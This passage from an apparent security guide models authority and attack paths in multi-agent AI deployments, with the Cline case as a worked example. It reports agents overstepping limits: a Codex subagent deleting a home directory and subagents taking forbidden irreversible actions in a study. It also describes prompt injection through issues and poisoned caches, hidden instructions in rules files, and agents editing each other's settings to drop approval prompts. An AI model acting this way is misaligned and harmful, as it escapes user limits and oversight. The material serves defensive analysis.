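Microsoft says that a tool using the user's credentials runs with that user's data access. Microsoft supports this in Teams and on custom websites, but not in mobile apps. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* describes a third identity, the agent's own Entra identity, which new agents can receive automatically and use to log in to channels and services. One agent may therefore use its own identity on the channel where people talk to it and somebody else's inside a tool, so the modeller has to check each tool separately.

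Administrators can block maker credentials. According to a Microsoft notice that itelio reposted, the control for this was due to become generally available on August 25, 2026, and is off by default. The edge to the maker's credential is therefore possible in any environment where nobody has turned the control on.

### How far scopes limit delegation

A scope is the set of operations that one party delegates to another. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, state the standard bound for a chain of delegations. If the edges along one path have scopes C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ, the operations D that the last agent may perform through that path satisfy:

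D ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

Suppose user U delegates to agent X, which delegates to agent Z. The operations involve branch B, label L and registry P of the worked deployment.

| Edge | Scope |
|---|---|
| U → X | read B, write B, attach L |
| X → Z | read B, write B, publish to P |
| Intersection | read B, write B |

Z cannot attach the label through this path because X did not delegate that operation. Z cannot publish either, because X never received the right to publish and so could not delegate it.

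Now suppose U also delegates "read B, attach L" to another agent, Y, and Y delegates "attach L" to Z. The intersection along this path is "attach L". Z's total is the union of the two results:

{read B, write B} ∪ {attach L} = {read B, write B, attach L}

Narrowing one path takes an operation away from Z only if no other path supplies it. An administrator who wants to stop Z from labelling its own work therefore can't rely on finding no labelling right on the path through X, because another path may supply it.

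The union also understates what Z can cause. Neither path alone satisfies the worked deployment's rule {B and L} → M, but Z can write a change using X's delegation and label it using Y's. Z can therefore get its own change into the main branch M, although none of the four scopes includes "change M".

Khan and Syed's design does not prevent this. It checks each request against the path that supports it and does not let a request combine permissions from unrelated paths. But writing and labelling are two separate requests, each valid on its own path. The design would need a further rule to keep the same agent from doing both.

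They also use "effective authority" more narrowly than Miller uses "authority", to mean the delegated operations that an agent may perform at a given moment. In one of their examples, an agent may read and write until a signal arrives that an agent further up the chain is in a degraded state, after which it may only read. A pre-release graph should use the full delegated set, since such a signal may come late or not at all. Even that set contains only direct operations. In the nightly release, the coding subagent's edit reached the registry even though the subagent's scope included no publishing operation.

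The bound also assumes that every request passes through a trusted check, and it does not cover credentials that an agent obtained some other way. A maker's credential in Copilot Studio is effectively another path into the agent, starting at the maker. Reducing the user's scope does not change that path.

### Limits written only in a prompt

If a subagent has a tool that sends email, the graph should keep the edge to that tool even when the orchestrator tells the subagent to draft an email and leave the sending to the user. Anthropic treats instructions about spawning the same way. Claude Opus 5 starts subagents more readily than earlier models, and a developer can add an instruction against it, but Anthropic writes that such an instruction "only steers Claude" and recommends also setting limits on depth, number and cost. Claude Code enforces those limits regardless of the model's output.

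*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent running with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorized. In an authority graph, the agent's edge would go to the whole file system, because the wording of the request did not limit the agent's access.

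Xu and colleagues also measured how often delegation leads agents to exceed a user's limits when nobody is attacking. They wrote 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task involves preparatory work, with certain actions reserved for the user's approval. In one, the agents must check vendor payments and draft a batch, but must not issue any payment. The agents have the tools for the reserved actions too, so they can overstep just by trying to finish the job. A task has about three reserved actions on average, and 99% of these actions are irreversible.

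The study compared a single agent, networks of two to eight peers, and trees in which one to three levels of supervisors pass work down to agents that use the tools. The table gives averages over five language models, for agents without specialized roles or added defences.

| Arrangement | Tasks with a forbidden action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peer networks | 0.6–0.8% | 85.7–87.0% |
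| One supervisor level | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two supervisor levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three supervisor levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

The number of agents does not explain the increase. A network of eight peers has as many tool-using agents as the three-level tree, and its rate was 0.6%. But deeper trees have more handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

Xu and colleagues attribute the violations to handoffs that pass on the task but lose the user's limit. More than seven in ten of these losses happened at the first handoff. But their figures suggest that lost limits explain only some of the violations. In three-level trees built on Qwen3.7 Plus, 33.5% of tasks included a forbidden action, while the limit was weakened or missing in only 1.3%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.0% of tasks included a forbidden action, although the limit was weakened or missing in 50.5%. Many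 of the Qwen agents therefore apparently broke a limit they had received, while the Sol agents mostly avoided forbidden actions even without it. A single language model judged whether the limit survived. In a calibration sample, it missed about a sixth of the losses that human raters found, which seems too few to explain the gap in the Qwen results.

Testing each model separately would not have predicted how a mixed team behaved. Across the supervisor trees, teams using only GPT-5.6 Sol took forbidden actions in 1.0% of tasks, and teams using only the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did so in about 9.4%. When Sol supervised Nano workers, the rate was 24.9%.

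The tasks were synthetic and did not include coding, so these percentages may not carry over to a software project, but the graph doesn't depend on the exact rate. Even the single agents sometimes took a forbidden action with no attacker present, so a limit that exists only in a prompt doesn't remove the edge from the graph.

The same experiments tested two defences that enforce limits outside the prompt. The first turns the user's original request into a rule for each tool and checks every call against these rules, whatever the agents have told each other since. It reduced forbidden actions for every model tested and lowered overall task completion by 1.6 percentage points. The second passes the rules down the chain and lets each agent tighten them. It eliminated forbidden actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls needed for the task, because agents handing over work could not foresee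 what the next agent would need and tightened the rules too much.

Checking calls against the original request seems the better of the two for daily use, but it only partly narrows an edge. A language model writes the rules from the request at run time, so nobody can inspect them before release. If an engineer fixes the rules in advance and ordinary software enforces them on every call, the modeller can remove the edges those rules block.

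### Reports that travel upwards

An orchestrator usually reads its subagents' reports. If the text of a report can change what the orchestrator does next, the graph needs an edge from the subagent to the orchestrator, because an outsider who misleads the subagent may also be able to direct the orchestrator.

In the Claude SDK, only the subagent's final message returns to the parent. Claude Code scans that message first and alters text that imitates system tags or the start of a new conversation turn. It also puts a warning above messages that contain such tags or mention the permission settings. According to Anthropic, the scan never removes or rewords the subagent's text, so a report such as "the fix works, now ask the coding agent to apply it" would arrive in full. The scan makes some forgeries harder, but the graph still has an edge from the subagent to the parent.

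Even with a fixed return format, a worker may be able to pass instructions to the orchestrator through free-text fields. For batch jobs, Codex can require each worker to return a record with set fields, which in OpenAI's example include "summary" and "follow_up", both free text. If the orchestrator received only "passed" or "failed", a misled worker could still return the wrong answer but could not send it instructions. The modeller would then need an edge only to the decision that depends on the answer.

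The worked deployment has no edge from T or C to O. This is correct if O ignores the text of their reports and receives only a notice that each task has ended. If O read T's reports, the graph would need T → O, and T would gain this path:

```
T --> O --> C --> HC --> Kr --> B
```

T could have O instruct C to write a change of T's choosing to the feature branch. T can already attach the approval label through the issue tool, so the change could also enter the main branch. Giving T and C separate tools would no longer prevent one agent from both writing and approving a change. When an orchestrator acts on free text from all of its subagents, each subagent can reach whatever the others can.

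Khan and Syed allow for influence from subagent to parent. In their model, if a subagent takes in malicious content, a security event can mark the parent's related work for reassessment without treating the parent as compromised in its other tasks. The mechanism starts only after something detects the problem, so a graph made before release can't rely on it.

Reports carry both influence and information upwards. Tallam describes one agent that retrieves data from dataset X, another that retrieves data from Y, and a third that combines their results for a user. Each retrieval may be permitted even though the combination reveals something that neither dataset shows alone. A conjunctive rule can represent this, with both datasets as conditions and the combined result as a separate node.

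### Types of delegation

Some delegations are conditional. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines six types of delegation for agents and expresses most of them as relations in a graph. That graph determines whether an agent may have access when it requests it. An authority graph is made before release, so it has to treat several of the types differently.

| Type | When the agent may act | How to draw it before release |
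|---|---|---|
| Full | Whenever the delegator may | An edge to the delegator's identity |
| Scoped | For certain actions or resources | Edges only for those actions and resources |
| Conditional | While a condition holds, such as being in the EU | A conjunctive rule, with the condition as a node |
| Depth-bounded | Within a set number of further delegations | One copy of the agent for each number remaining |
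| Temporal | During a set period | A plain edge, as if permanent |
| Group | After enough people approve | One conjunctive rule for each sufficient group |

A condition needs a node because somebody may be able to influence it. If an agent can choose the server it runs on, it might satisfy the EU condition itself. If the modeller can't find out who controls a condition, a plain edge is the safe choice.

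Suppose a group delegation lets any two of the reviewers a, b and c approve an action x. The graph needs three rules: {a and b} → x, {a and c} → x and {b and c} → x. Ibrahim and Li suggest checking the number of approvals before the delegation enters their graph. That works when a request is made, but a modeller needs the separate rules to see whether an agent could supply two approvals by itself.

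A depth limit restricts how many levels down agents can delegate work, which matters only if agents at different depths can do different things. If one node represents all the subagents that an orchestrator may start, the limit doesn't change what that node reaches.

Ibrahim and Li combine these conditions in an "authorization envelope". In their example, Bob may view a folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent may view the folder only while Bob's delegation is valid and the agent has an active session in the part of the organization the folder belongs to. The agent loses access when the hour ends. Like the path bound, the envelope covers what the agent may access but not what it can cause by using the contents.

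### What revocation requires

When somebody revokes a delegation, the result depends on which other delegations exist. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, show that a record of who can currently reach whom is not enough to work this out. Here an edge is a grant of some right, and an agent has the right if a path of grants leads to it from the organization:

```
Case 1:  Org --> A1 --> A2

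Case 2:  Org --> A1 --> A2
         Org --> A2
```

In both cases, the organization reaches both agents and A1 reaches A2, so the closures are identical. If the organization revokes its grant to A1, A2 loses the right in case 1 and keeps it in case 2. A system that stored only the closure could not determine whether A2 should keep the right.

The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of agents. In a chain from the organization through three agents, Org → A1 → A2 → A3, three shortcuts are possible (Org → A2, Org → A3 and A1 → A3), and adding any of them leaves the closure unchanged. That gives 2³ = 8 sets of grants with the same closure. A chain of N agents has N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts, so 16 agents allow 120 shortcuts and 2¹²⁰ sets. Choi and colleagues prove that some future sequence of revocations and uses can distinguish any two of these sets. The memory needed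 for each right grows in proportion to N without revocation and to N² with it.

The modeller should therefore store the direct grants and recompute the closure after removing one. This can be done from the worked deployment's 17 rules, but not from a saved list of what each agent reaches.

The system's revocation rule also affects what an agent can reach. Under what Choi and colleagues call persistent edges, revoking Org → A1 in case 1 leaves the grant A1 → A2 on record. If the organization later restores A1's right, A2 automatically regains its right too. Under cascading revocation, the system also deletes A1 → A2, so A1 would have to grant the right again.

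Language models seem poor at keeping track of this. Choi and colleagues gave four models pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. With only a short extract of the events, the models got both answers right in 0 to 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, they got both right in 15 or 16. The test is small, but it suggests that ordinary software should keep this record.

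In their model, using a right never changes the graph, but in a deployment, the effects of an action can outlast the right to perform it. If C writes to the feature branch and somebody then revokes Kr, C can make no further changes with that token, but the earlier change stays in the branch.

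## Edges through shared workspaces, caches, memory and instruction files

A change that stays in a branch can affect every agent that later reads the branch, even if the writer has no other connection to those agents. In the worked deployment, T's shell can save files in the build cache W, and R restores files from W and runs them. Whoever directs T can therefore also direct R, even though T and R never exchange messages or assign each other work. Shared folders, memory stores and instruction files can connect agents in the same way.

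Applying Bishop and Snyder's de facto rules would show that T's information can reach R. How much control T gains depends on what R does with that information.

### Reading, following and running

| Connection | What the reader does with the content | Edge from the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Write-read | Uses it only as data, such as a number or a label | To whatever that data determines, and to any place the reader copies it |
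| Write-follow | Gives it to a language model, which may treat it as an instruction | To the agent |
| Write-run | Executes it as code | To the process that executes it |

All three connections begin with the same edge, from the writer to the resource, but they differ in how the reader handles the content. A single file can have all three. For example, a licence checker looks up one field in the file that describes a software package, a coding agent may obey a sentence in it, and an installer runs the commands it lists. The modeller therefore has to label each edge that leaves the resource.

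Write-read connections can be harmful even when the program doing the writing ignores any instructions in the text it copies. Suppose a script copies the titles of new issues into a changelog, and a release agent later loads the changelog. A stranger who opens an issue can't direct the script, but the stranger's words still reach the agent. The graph therefore needs an edge from the issue to the changelog and another from the changelog to the agent.

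Write-run usually gives more control than write-follow. Code running in an agent's process can read any key stored there, including keys that no tool exposes to the model, and can usually change the agent's prompt. The model has no chance to refuse. If an agent has a shell, following an instruction can amount to running code.

A read permission does not show whether a connection lets an agent only read content or also take instructions from it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may have permission to read an email but not to take instructions from it.

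Some defences mark outside text or train the model to ignore instructions in it. Surapani and colleagues accept that these lower the rate of successful attacks, but consider even a few percent too high for irreversible actions, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds 3% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

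The write-follow edge should therefore stay. A modeller can replace it with a write-read edge only if ordinary software stops the text from changing what the agent does. CaMeL, one of the systems in the review, derives the steps from the user's trusted request and runs them in its own interpreter. Text that the agent reads later can't change those steps, even if the model would otherwise follow it. The text could presumably still supply a false invoice total, so the edge to the payment amount remains.

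### Memory

A memory store connects an agent to its own later sessions. Surapani and colleagues cite experiments by Patlan and others in which agents were sometimes more vulnerable to false memories than to misleading text in their current input, because they treated the stored entries as established context. If outsiders can influence what goes into the store, the graph needs a write-follow edge from the store to every kind of session that loads it.

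Agents can also pass unsafe practices to each other. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had persistent memory, email, file systems and shells. The eleven case studies include this kind of spread, but the exercise was exploratory, so it can't show how often it happens.

### One node for each shared resource

The modeller could leave out the resource and draw an edge from every writer to every reader. With w writers and r readers, that takes up to w × r edges, whereas a resource node needs only w + r. If five jobs write to a cache and eight others read from it, the direct edges number 5 × 8 = 40, against 5 + 8 = 13 with a node for the cache. A sixth writer would add eight edges to the first graph and one to the second. (With two writers and two readers, both methods need four.)

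The resource node also shows where to separate the jobs. Suppose that three of the five writers process text from strangers, and that two of the eight readers hold publishing credentials. In the graph without a cache node, the dangerous connections are 3 × 2 = 6 of the 40 edges, and nothing shows that all six depend on the same cache. With the node, an engineer can see that the release jobs need a cache of their own, which only the two trusted writers can change:

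```
One cache:    5 writers --> W  --> 8 readers    13 edges

Two caches:   5 writers --> W1 --> 6 readers    11 edges
              2 writers --> W2 --> 2 readers     4 edges
```

A direct edge between two agents can also stand for more than one route, such as a shared cache and a shared branch. If somebody later separates the caches, the modeller can't tell from the graph whether to delete the edge.

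### Instruction files and tool configuration

The edge from an instruction file to each agent that loads it is a write-follow edge. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore act through all of those agents, under each agent's own identity. Suppose that a documentation agent and a finance agent load the same file G. An editor of G who has no account on the website or in the payment system can reach both through the agents, and the two systems will probably log only the agents' accounts. If agents a₁ to aₙ load G, and A(x) stands for everything x can reach, then:

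A(G) ⊇ A(a₁) ∪ A(a₂) ∪ … ∪ A(aₙ)

A(G) can be larger than the union because of conjunctive rules. If one agent can write a change and another can approve it, an editor of G can get the change written and approved.

Configuration files for coding agents often have a write-run edge as well. They can contain hooks, commands that the software runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Tenable, a security company, argues that these files are the only class of file that developers trust as settings, the editing software executes automatically, and the model treats as authoritative. It adds that they tend to get through code reviews, which concentrate on what the product does.

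Review can also fail simply because the reviewer can't see some of the instructions. SC Media describes a technique, found by researchers at the security company Pillar, for hiding instructions in an agent's rules file using characters that the agent can read but people can't see. The characters can also be invisible on the GitHub page where a reviewer examines a proposed change. Unless other software reveals or rejects hidden characters, a reviewer's approval of a rules file is weak evidence that anyone checked its instructions.

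In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how two coding agents on one machine can release each other from their restrictions. He had already shown that a misled agent could edit its own settings, for example to stop asking the user for approval. Willison (2025) notes that sensible agents can no longer change their own settings, but that running several agents on the same machine reopens the problem:

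```
A --> settings of B --> B
B --> settings of A --> A
```

Locking each agent out of its own settings removes neither path. If each of n agents can write to every agent's settings, including its own, there are n² write edges. The locks remove n and leave n(n − 1), so four agents would still have 12 of their 16 edges. Removing the rest requires a control outside the agents, such as file permissions that block them all from writing to any agent's settings.

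Attackers have also used configuration files in real attacks. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that used a stolen GitHub token to add configuration files for four coding tools to every repository its victim could change. Some of the hooks in these files ran as soon as a developer opened the project, with the developer's full permissions and no warning. Fogel's company, Pillar, reported that the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June 2026.

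### The Cline case as a graph

At Cline, the path from a stranger's issue to the published package included a write-follow edge and a write-run edge:

```
any GitHub user
      |
      v
    issue
      |  follow
      v
triage agent --> shell --> build cache
                                |  run
                                v
                       nightly release jobs
                          |--> VS Code Marketplace token
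                          |--> Open VSX token
                          |--> npm token --> npm package
```

The triage agent had no publishing credentials. According to Khan, the only secret directly exposed to it was the key for Anthropic's model service. Willison (2026) writes that this would have limited the damage if the agent had not shared a cache with the release jobs. The connection was also easy to miss because, as Rizwan notes, a GitHub job can use the repository's cache even if its configuration never mentions caching.

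The release jobs held three tokens, one for npm and one for each of two sites that distribute editor extensions. Cline later told Khan that production releases had required a maintainer's approval, which helped reduce the exposure. But the nightly tokens could publish a production version without that approval, so the graph needs an unconditional edge from each token to what it can publish.

| Date | Event |
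|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent. |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the vulnerability privately. |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests somebody has tampered with the cache. |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the triage agent and stops using the cache in its release jobs. |
| February 10 | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. |
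| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials. |
| February 17 | Somebody uses the npm token that Cline had failed to revoke to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool. |

Khan demonstrated only the start of the path. Using his own key in a copy of the repository, he showed that text in an issue could make Claude run a command, and it worked in every attempt. He worked out the rest from Cline's job files and how GitHub's cache behaves.

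Someone else carried out the later compromise, and their route is less certain. Khan found signs of cache tampering in the failed release jobs. He considers the triage agent "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the intruder came in that way. There is firmer evidence for the final step, as OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records that an unauthorized party published the package with a compromised npm token.

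The confirmed harm was small. Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours, and its installer also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. Rizwan reports that the Cline program was identical to the previous version and that the VS Code and JetBrains extensions were unaffected. Cline's own audit found no other unauthorized release between December 21 and February 17. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that user data was exposed. An attacker could have done far more harm with the exposed tokens, because they also covered the VS Code extension. Khan cites a Cline announcement of five million installs.

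Several changes, some of them made only after the incident, would remove or narrow edges on this path:

| Edge | Change |
|---|---|
| Triage agent → shell | Khan advises giving a triage agent no shell and no tools for writing files. |
| Shell → build cache | Since June 2026, GitHub has given many jobs that outsiders can trigger read-only access to the shared cache. |
| Build cache → release jobs | Cline no longer uses the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. |
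| npm token → npm package | Khan advises publishing nightly versions as a separate package, with a token limited to that package. |

*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (GitHub, 2026) describes another npm change, an optional setting that holds each new version until somebody approves it with a second login factor. When enabled, this setting replaces the last edge with the rule {npm token and approval} → npm package.

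Removing the triage agent's shell access would have broken the path from Cline's issues, but other jobs may write to the same cache. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes a May 11 attack that published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. The attack combined a poisoned cache with a job that handled outsiders' proposed changes unsafely, and InfoQ does not list an AI agent among the weaknesses. The attackers extracted a token while the release process was running and did not directly compromise npm credentials, so giving up long-lived npm tokens, as Cline has done, would probably not have stopped them.

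GitHub's restriction would probably have removed the triage agent's edge to the cache, because outsiders could trigger Cline's job and it used the default branch's cache. GitHub's announcement does not list the event for new issues, however. The restriction depends on who can start a job, not on who wrote the text the job reads, so a triage agent that runs on a timer could still read strangers' issues and then write to the cache. Restricted jobs can still read the cache, which is one reason GitHub warns against storing secrets there.

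### The delegation graph and the information graph

Some edges in the Cline graph represent access that the project granted, such as the release job's use of the npm token. Others exist because content can influence whatever reads it. Surapani and colleagues recommend separate graphs for the two. Their delegation graph records who holds authority and who gave it to them, from the user down to the tools. Their information graph records where content such as documents, memory entries and tool outputs came from and where it can go. Tools appear in both graphs. For example, a user can authorize an agent to read a mailbox, which also contains text from strangers.

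In one of their examples, a user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in a mailbox, and one of the messages requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment tool accepts the subagent's valid credential. Their design would check both graphs before the payment. The delegation graph determines what authority is available, and the information graph shows that the request came from an email, which has no right to use that authority.

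Keeping the graphs separate has two advantages. An auditor checking who authorized a payment needs the chain of delegations, which should not include the stranger who wrote the email. Attenuation, the rule that an agent should not delegate more than it holds, also makes sense only for delegation. A cache holds no rights but can still control what a package-publishing job does, so a program that checked a combined graph for attenuation would report every such edge as a faulty delegation.

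Before release, however, there is no particular tool call to check, and a path may switch between the two graphs several times. The Cline path does so when its edges are divided:

```
Delegation:    triage agent --> shell
               release job --> npm token --> package

Information:   issue --> triage agent
               shell --> cache --> release job
```

Let D be the delegation edges and I the information edges, and let * mean adding an edge from the start to the end of every path. The connection from the issue to the package appears in (D ∪ I)* but not in D* ∪ I*, so searching each graph thoroughly and then combining the results would still miss it.

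A check before release should therefore join the graphs wherever content can direct an agent or run as code. Write-read edges should lead only to the data they affect and its copies, since treating every flow of data as control would connect almost everything. If each edge is labeled by kind, an auditor can recover the delegation graph by filtering. Surapani and colleagues come close to a joined graph when they propose an inventory of each agent's tools, the data sources that can influence it, the subagents it can create and the person accountable for it. Their work is a review without new experiments, so it does not measure how many paths either approach finds.

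A joined graph can also include one of their run-time controls. They propose that an agent which has read untrusted content should need fresh authorization before it writes anything in the same session. The modeller can draw the agent as two nodes, A₀ before it reads such content and A₁ afterwards:

```
mailbox --> A1
A0 --> payment tool
{A1 and approval} --> payment tool
```

A stranger who can send email can reach A₁ but can't make a payment without the approval. This holds only if the restriction still applies after the session ends. If A₁ can save a note to memory and A₀ loads it the next day, the graph gains the path A₁ → memory → A₀ → payment tool, and the stranger no longer needs the approval.

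## Computing everything an agent can reach

A reviewer can easily spot a stranger's path through the memory store to the payment tool in a graph of six nodes. The worked example has 17 nodes, enough for a reviewer to miss a path, and a company's full deployment may have thousands. A short program can find every path in the graph. It can also determine whether T, the triage agent, can publish to the package registry P without a connection to the publishing tool or write access to either branch.

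### Following ordinary edges

Breadth-first search finds everything that a node can reach through ordinary edges. The program keeps a queue, which at first holds only the starting node. It takes the first node off the queue, follows each edge that leaves it, and adds any node it has not met before to the back of the queue. It stops when the queue is empty. From T, the search finds:

| Edges from T | Nodes found |
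|---|---|
| 0 | T |
| 1 | I, HT |
| 2 | Ki, W |
| 3 | L, R |
| 4 | Q |
| 5 | Kp |
| 6 | P |

T reaches 10 nodes, including itself and P. The path to P is T → HT → W → R → Q → Kp → P. T uses its shell to save a file in the build cache, the release agent R restores and runs the file, and R's publishing tool uploads the result. The coding agent C reaches only itself, HC, Kr and B, so it cannot publish on its own.

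The search handles each node and each edge at most once, so it takes time proportional to n + m on a graph with n nodes and m edges.

From the orchestrator O, the same search finds 15 of the 17 nodes, missing the main branch M and the instruction file F. O can reach M by telling C to write a change and T to attach the approval label, which together satisfy the rule {B and L} → M, but breadth-first search cannot apply a rule with two conditions.

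### Waiting for several conditions

The remedy is to give each rule a counter of the conditions it still lacks. Whenever the program takes a node off the queue, it subtracts one from the counter of every rule that has this node as a condition. A rule fires when its counter reaches zero, and its result joins the queue unless the program has already found it. An ordinary edge is a rule with one condition, so the same procedure covers both kinds:

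```
def closure(start, rules):
    needed_by = {}
    unmet = []
    for r, (conditions, result) in enumerate(rules):
        unmet.append(len(conditions))
        for node in conditions:
            needed_by.setdefault(node, []).append(r)

    reached = set(start)
    queue = list(reached)
    while queue:
        node = queue.pop()
        for r in needed_by.get(node, []):
            unmet[r] -= 1
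            result = rules[r][1]
            if unmet[r] == 0 and result not in reached:
                reached.add(result)
                queue.append(result)
    return reached
```

(This version takes nodes off the end of the queue. The order doesn't affect the result.)

*Directed Hypergraphs and Applications* (Gallo, Longo and colleagues, 1990) describes this method under the name B-Visit, with counters that count up instead of down. A directed hypergraph is a graph whose edges may start from several nodes at once, as the rule for M does.

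With m rules and at most k conditions in each, the program takes O(n + mk) time, because each node enters the queue once and each condition lowers a counter at most once. In the worked deployment, 16 of the 17 rules have one condition and the other has two, so the program lowers a counter at most 18 times, compared with the bound of mk = 17 × 2 = 34. With 10,000 rules of three conditions each, it would need at most 30,000 subtractions, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

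If the program also records which rule first added each node, an engineer can trace any result back to its causes. The trace splits at a conjunctive rule, because the engineer needs to see how the party met each condition.

### Results for the worked deployment

The procedure reaches all 17 nodes when it starts from O. T still reaches 10 nodes and C still reaches 4, because neither can satisfy both conditions for M.

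Suppose an engineer gives R a separate cache, which removes the rule W → R. T's reach falls to six nodes (T, I, Ki, L, HT and W), and C's stays at four. Both agents look safe when checked one at a time. But if one attacker can direct both, perhaps through a document that both read, the search has to start from T and C together. When the search takes L off the queue, the counter for {B and L} → M falls from 2 to 1. When it takes B off, the counter falls to 0 and M becomes reachable, followed by F, R, Q, Kp and P. Together, the two agents reach 16 nodes, everything except O.

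| Rules | Start | Nodes reached | Reaches P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | T | 10 | Yes |
| As given | C | 4 | No |
| As given | O | 17 | Yes |
| W → R removed | T | 6 | No |
| W → R removed | C | 4 | No |
| W → R removed | T and C | 16 | Yes |
| W → R removed, B → M and L → M replace the conjunction | T | 12 | Yes, a false path |
| W → R removed, conjunction deleted | T and C | 10 | No, a missed path |
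| W → R removed, T → O added | T | 17 | Yes |

The seventh and eighth rows show what happens when a tool accepts only ordinary edges. If the modeller replaces the conjunction with B → M and L → M, T appears able to publish by labelling a branch, although it can't put a change in that branch. Gallo and colleagues' simpler procedure, Visit, has the same effect, because it crosses a rule as soon as it reaches any one of the rule's conditions. If the modeller deletes the conjunction instead, the search misses the pair's real path. Missing the path is worse, because it would lead somebody to approve the deployment.

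The last row adds one edge, from T to O, because O is an orchestrator that acts on T's reports. T can then reach everything, since it can direct O, which directs C. The separate cache no longer protects the registry, even from T alone.

Removing the issue tool's labelling operation (Ki → L) as well would close the remaining route. Without that rule and W → R, O reaches 10 nodes, not including P. The program can search for such repairs by removing rules and running again. Here there are only 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 pairs to try. The number of combinations grows quickly in larger graphs, and Gallo and colleagues show that finding the smallest set of rules to remove is NP-hard once rules can have several conditions. If the graph has only ordinary edges, standard algorithms solve the problem efficiently.

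### The same rules in Datalog

Datalog is a database language in which a programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and the software works out everything that follows from them. The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any node. The whole computation takes three rules:

```
node(o).  node(t).  node(c).      and so on for all 17 nodes
edge(o, t).  edge(o, c).          and so on for all 16 edges

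reach(X, X) :- node(X).
reach(X, Z) :- reach(X, Y), edge(Y, Z).
reach(X, m) :- reach(X, b), reach(X, l).
```

A single run of this version calculates what every node reaches. For the worked deployment, it derives 75 of the 289 possible `reach` facts, and ten of the 17 nodes reach P.

The last rule repeats X so that both conditions apply to the same party. If it read `reach(X, b), reach(Y, l)`, C would appear to open the main branch just because some other party could attach the label. To find what T and C can do together, the modeller adds a new node with an edge to each of them, as Gallo and colleagues do for any group of starting nodes. The new node reaches 17 nodes, counting itself and the 16 that the pair can reach together.

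Rules of this kind always have a single smallest solution. Garg's *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms* explains that if two sets of facts both satisfy all the rules, so does the set of facts they share. The smallest solution therefore contains only facts that the rules force to be true. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that rules with several conditions are equivalent to the simplest form of Datalog, which has no variables. Translating either into the other leaves the closure unchanged, so a team can use existing Datalog software instead of writing its own search. MulVAL, a tool for finding attack paths through computer networks, already does this.

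### Edges that pass on only some operations

So far, an edge from x to y gives x everything that y can reach. Many real connections give less, for example when one agent may ask another for a build but not for a publication. One way to calculate the result is to give each party a set of operations instead of a set of nodes:

A(x) = P(x) ∪ ⋃ over x→y of (A(y) ∩ L(x,y))

A(x) is the set of all operations that x can cause, P(x) is the set it can perform directly, and L(x,y) is the set it may trigger at y. P without an argument still means the registry. The equation starts with the operations x can perform directly and, for every y that x can call, adds the operations that y can cause and x may trigger there.

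A(x) depends on A(y), which may also depend on A(x). The program therefore starts with empty sets and applies the equation repeatedly until nothing changes. The sets can only grow in each round and there are finitely many operations, so the process must stop. The result is called the least fixed point. "Fixed" means another round changes nothing, and "least" means no smaller solution exists.

Suppose R can build and publish, T can attach labels, and O has no operations of its own. T may ask R only for a build. O may ask R for either operation and T for anything.

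| Round | A(R) | A(T) | A(O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | build, publish | label | none |
| 2 | build, publish | label, build | label, build, publish |
| 3 | no change | no change | no change |

In round 2, T's set becomes {label} ∪ ({build, publish} ∩ {build}) = {label, build}, so T can't publish. If O also acted on T's reports without limit, T would gain "publish" through O in the next round, so the restriction on T's own connection to R would achieve nothing.

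Starting from empty sets is important when agents can direct each other. Suppose edges run in both directions between T and O and both allow "delete" requests, but neither agent can delete the repository. Giving "delete" to both would satisfy the equation, because each would appear to get it from the other. Starting from empty sets gives the least fixed point, which excludes "delete" from both agents' sets.

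For a single path, the equation gives the same intersection as Khan and Syed's bound on delegation. Like that bound, it assumes that ordinary software enforces every limit. It also treats operations as unrelated to each other, and this can make the answer wrong. In the worked deployment, R runs files from the cache during a build, and T can write to the cache. T could plant a file, request a build, and have its code run beside the publishing tool. The Datalog version can include that connection:

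```
can(X, Op) :- direct(X, Op).
can(X, Op) :- edge(X, Y), limit(X, Y, Op), can(Y, Op).
can(X, publish) :- can(X, build), can(X, write_cache).
```

With the third rule, T can publish after all. The limit is useful only if builds run somewhere without access to the publishing tool, or if T can't influence what they run. The modeller has to find such rules by studying what each operation does, because the permission settings don't list them.

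### Agents that are safe only apart

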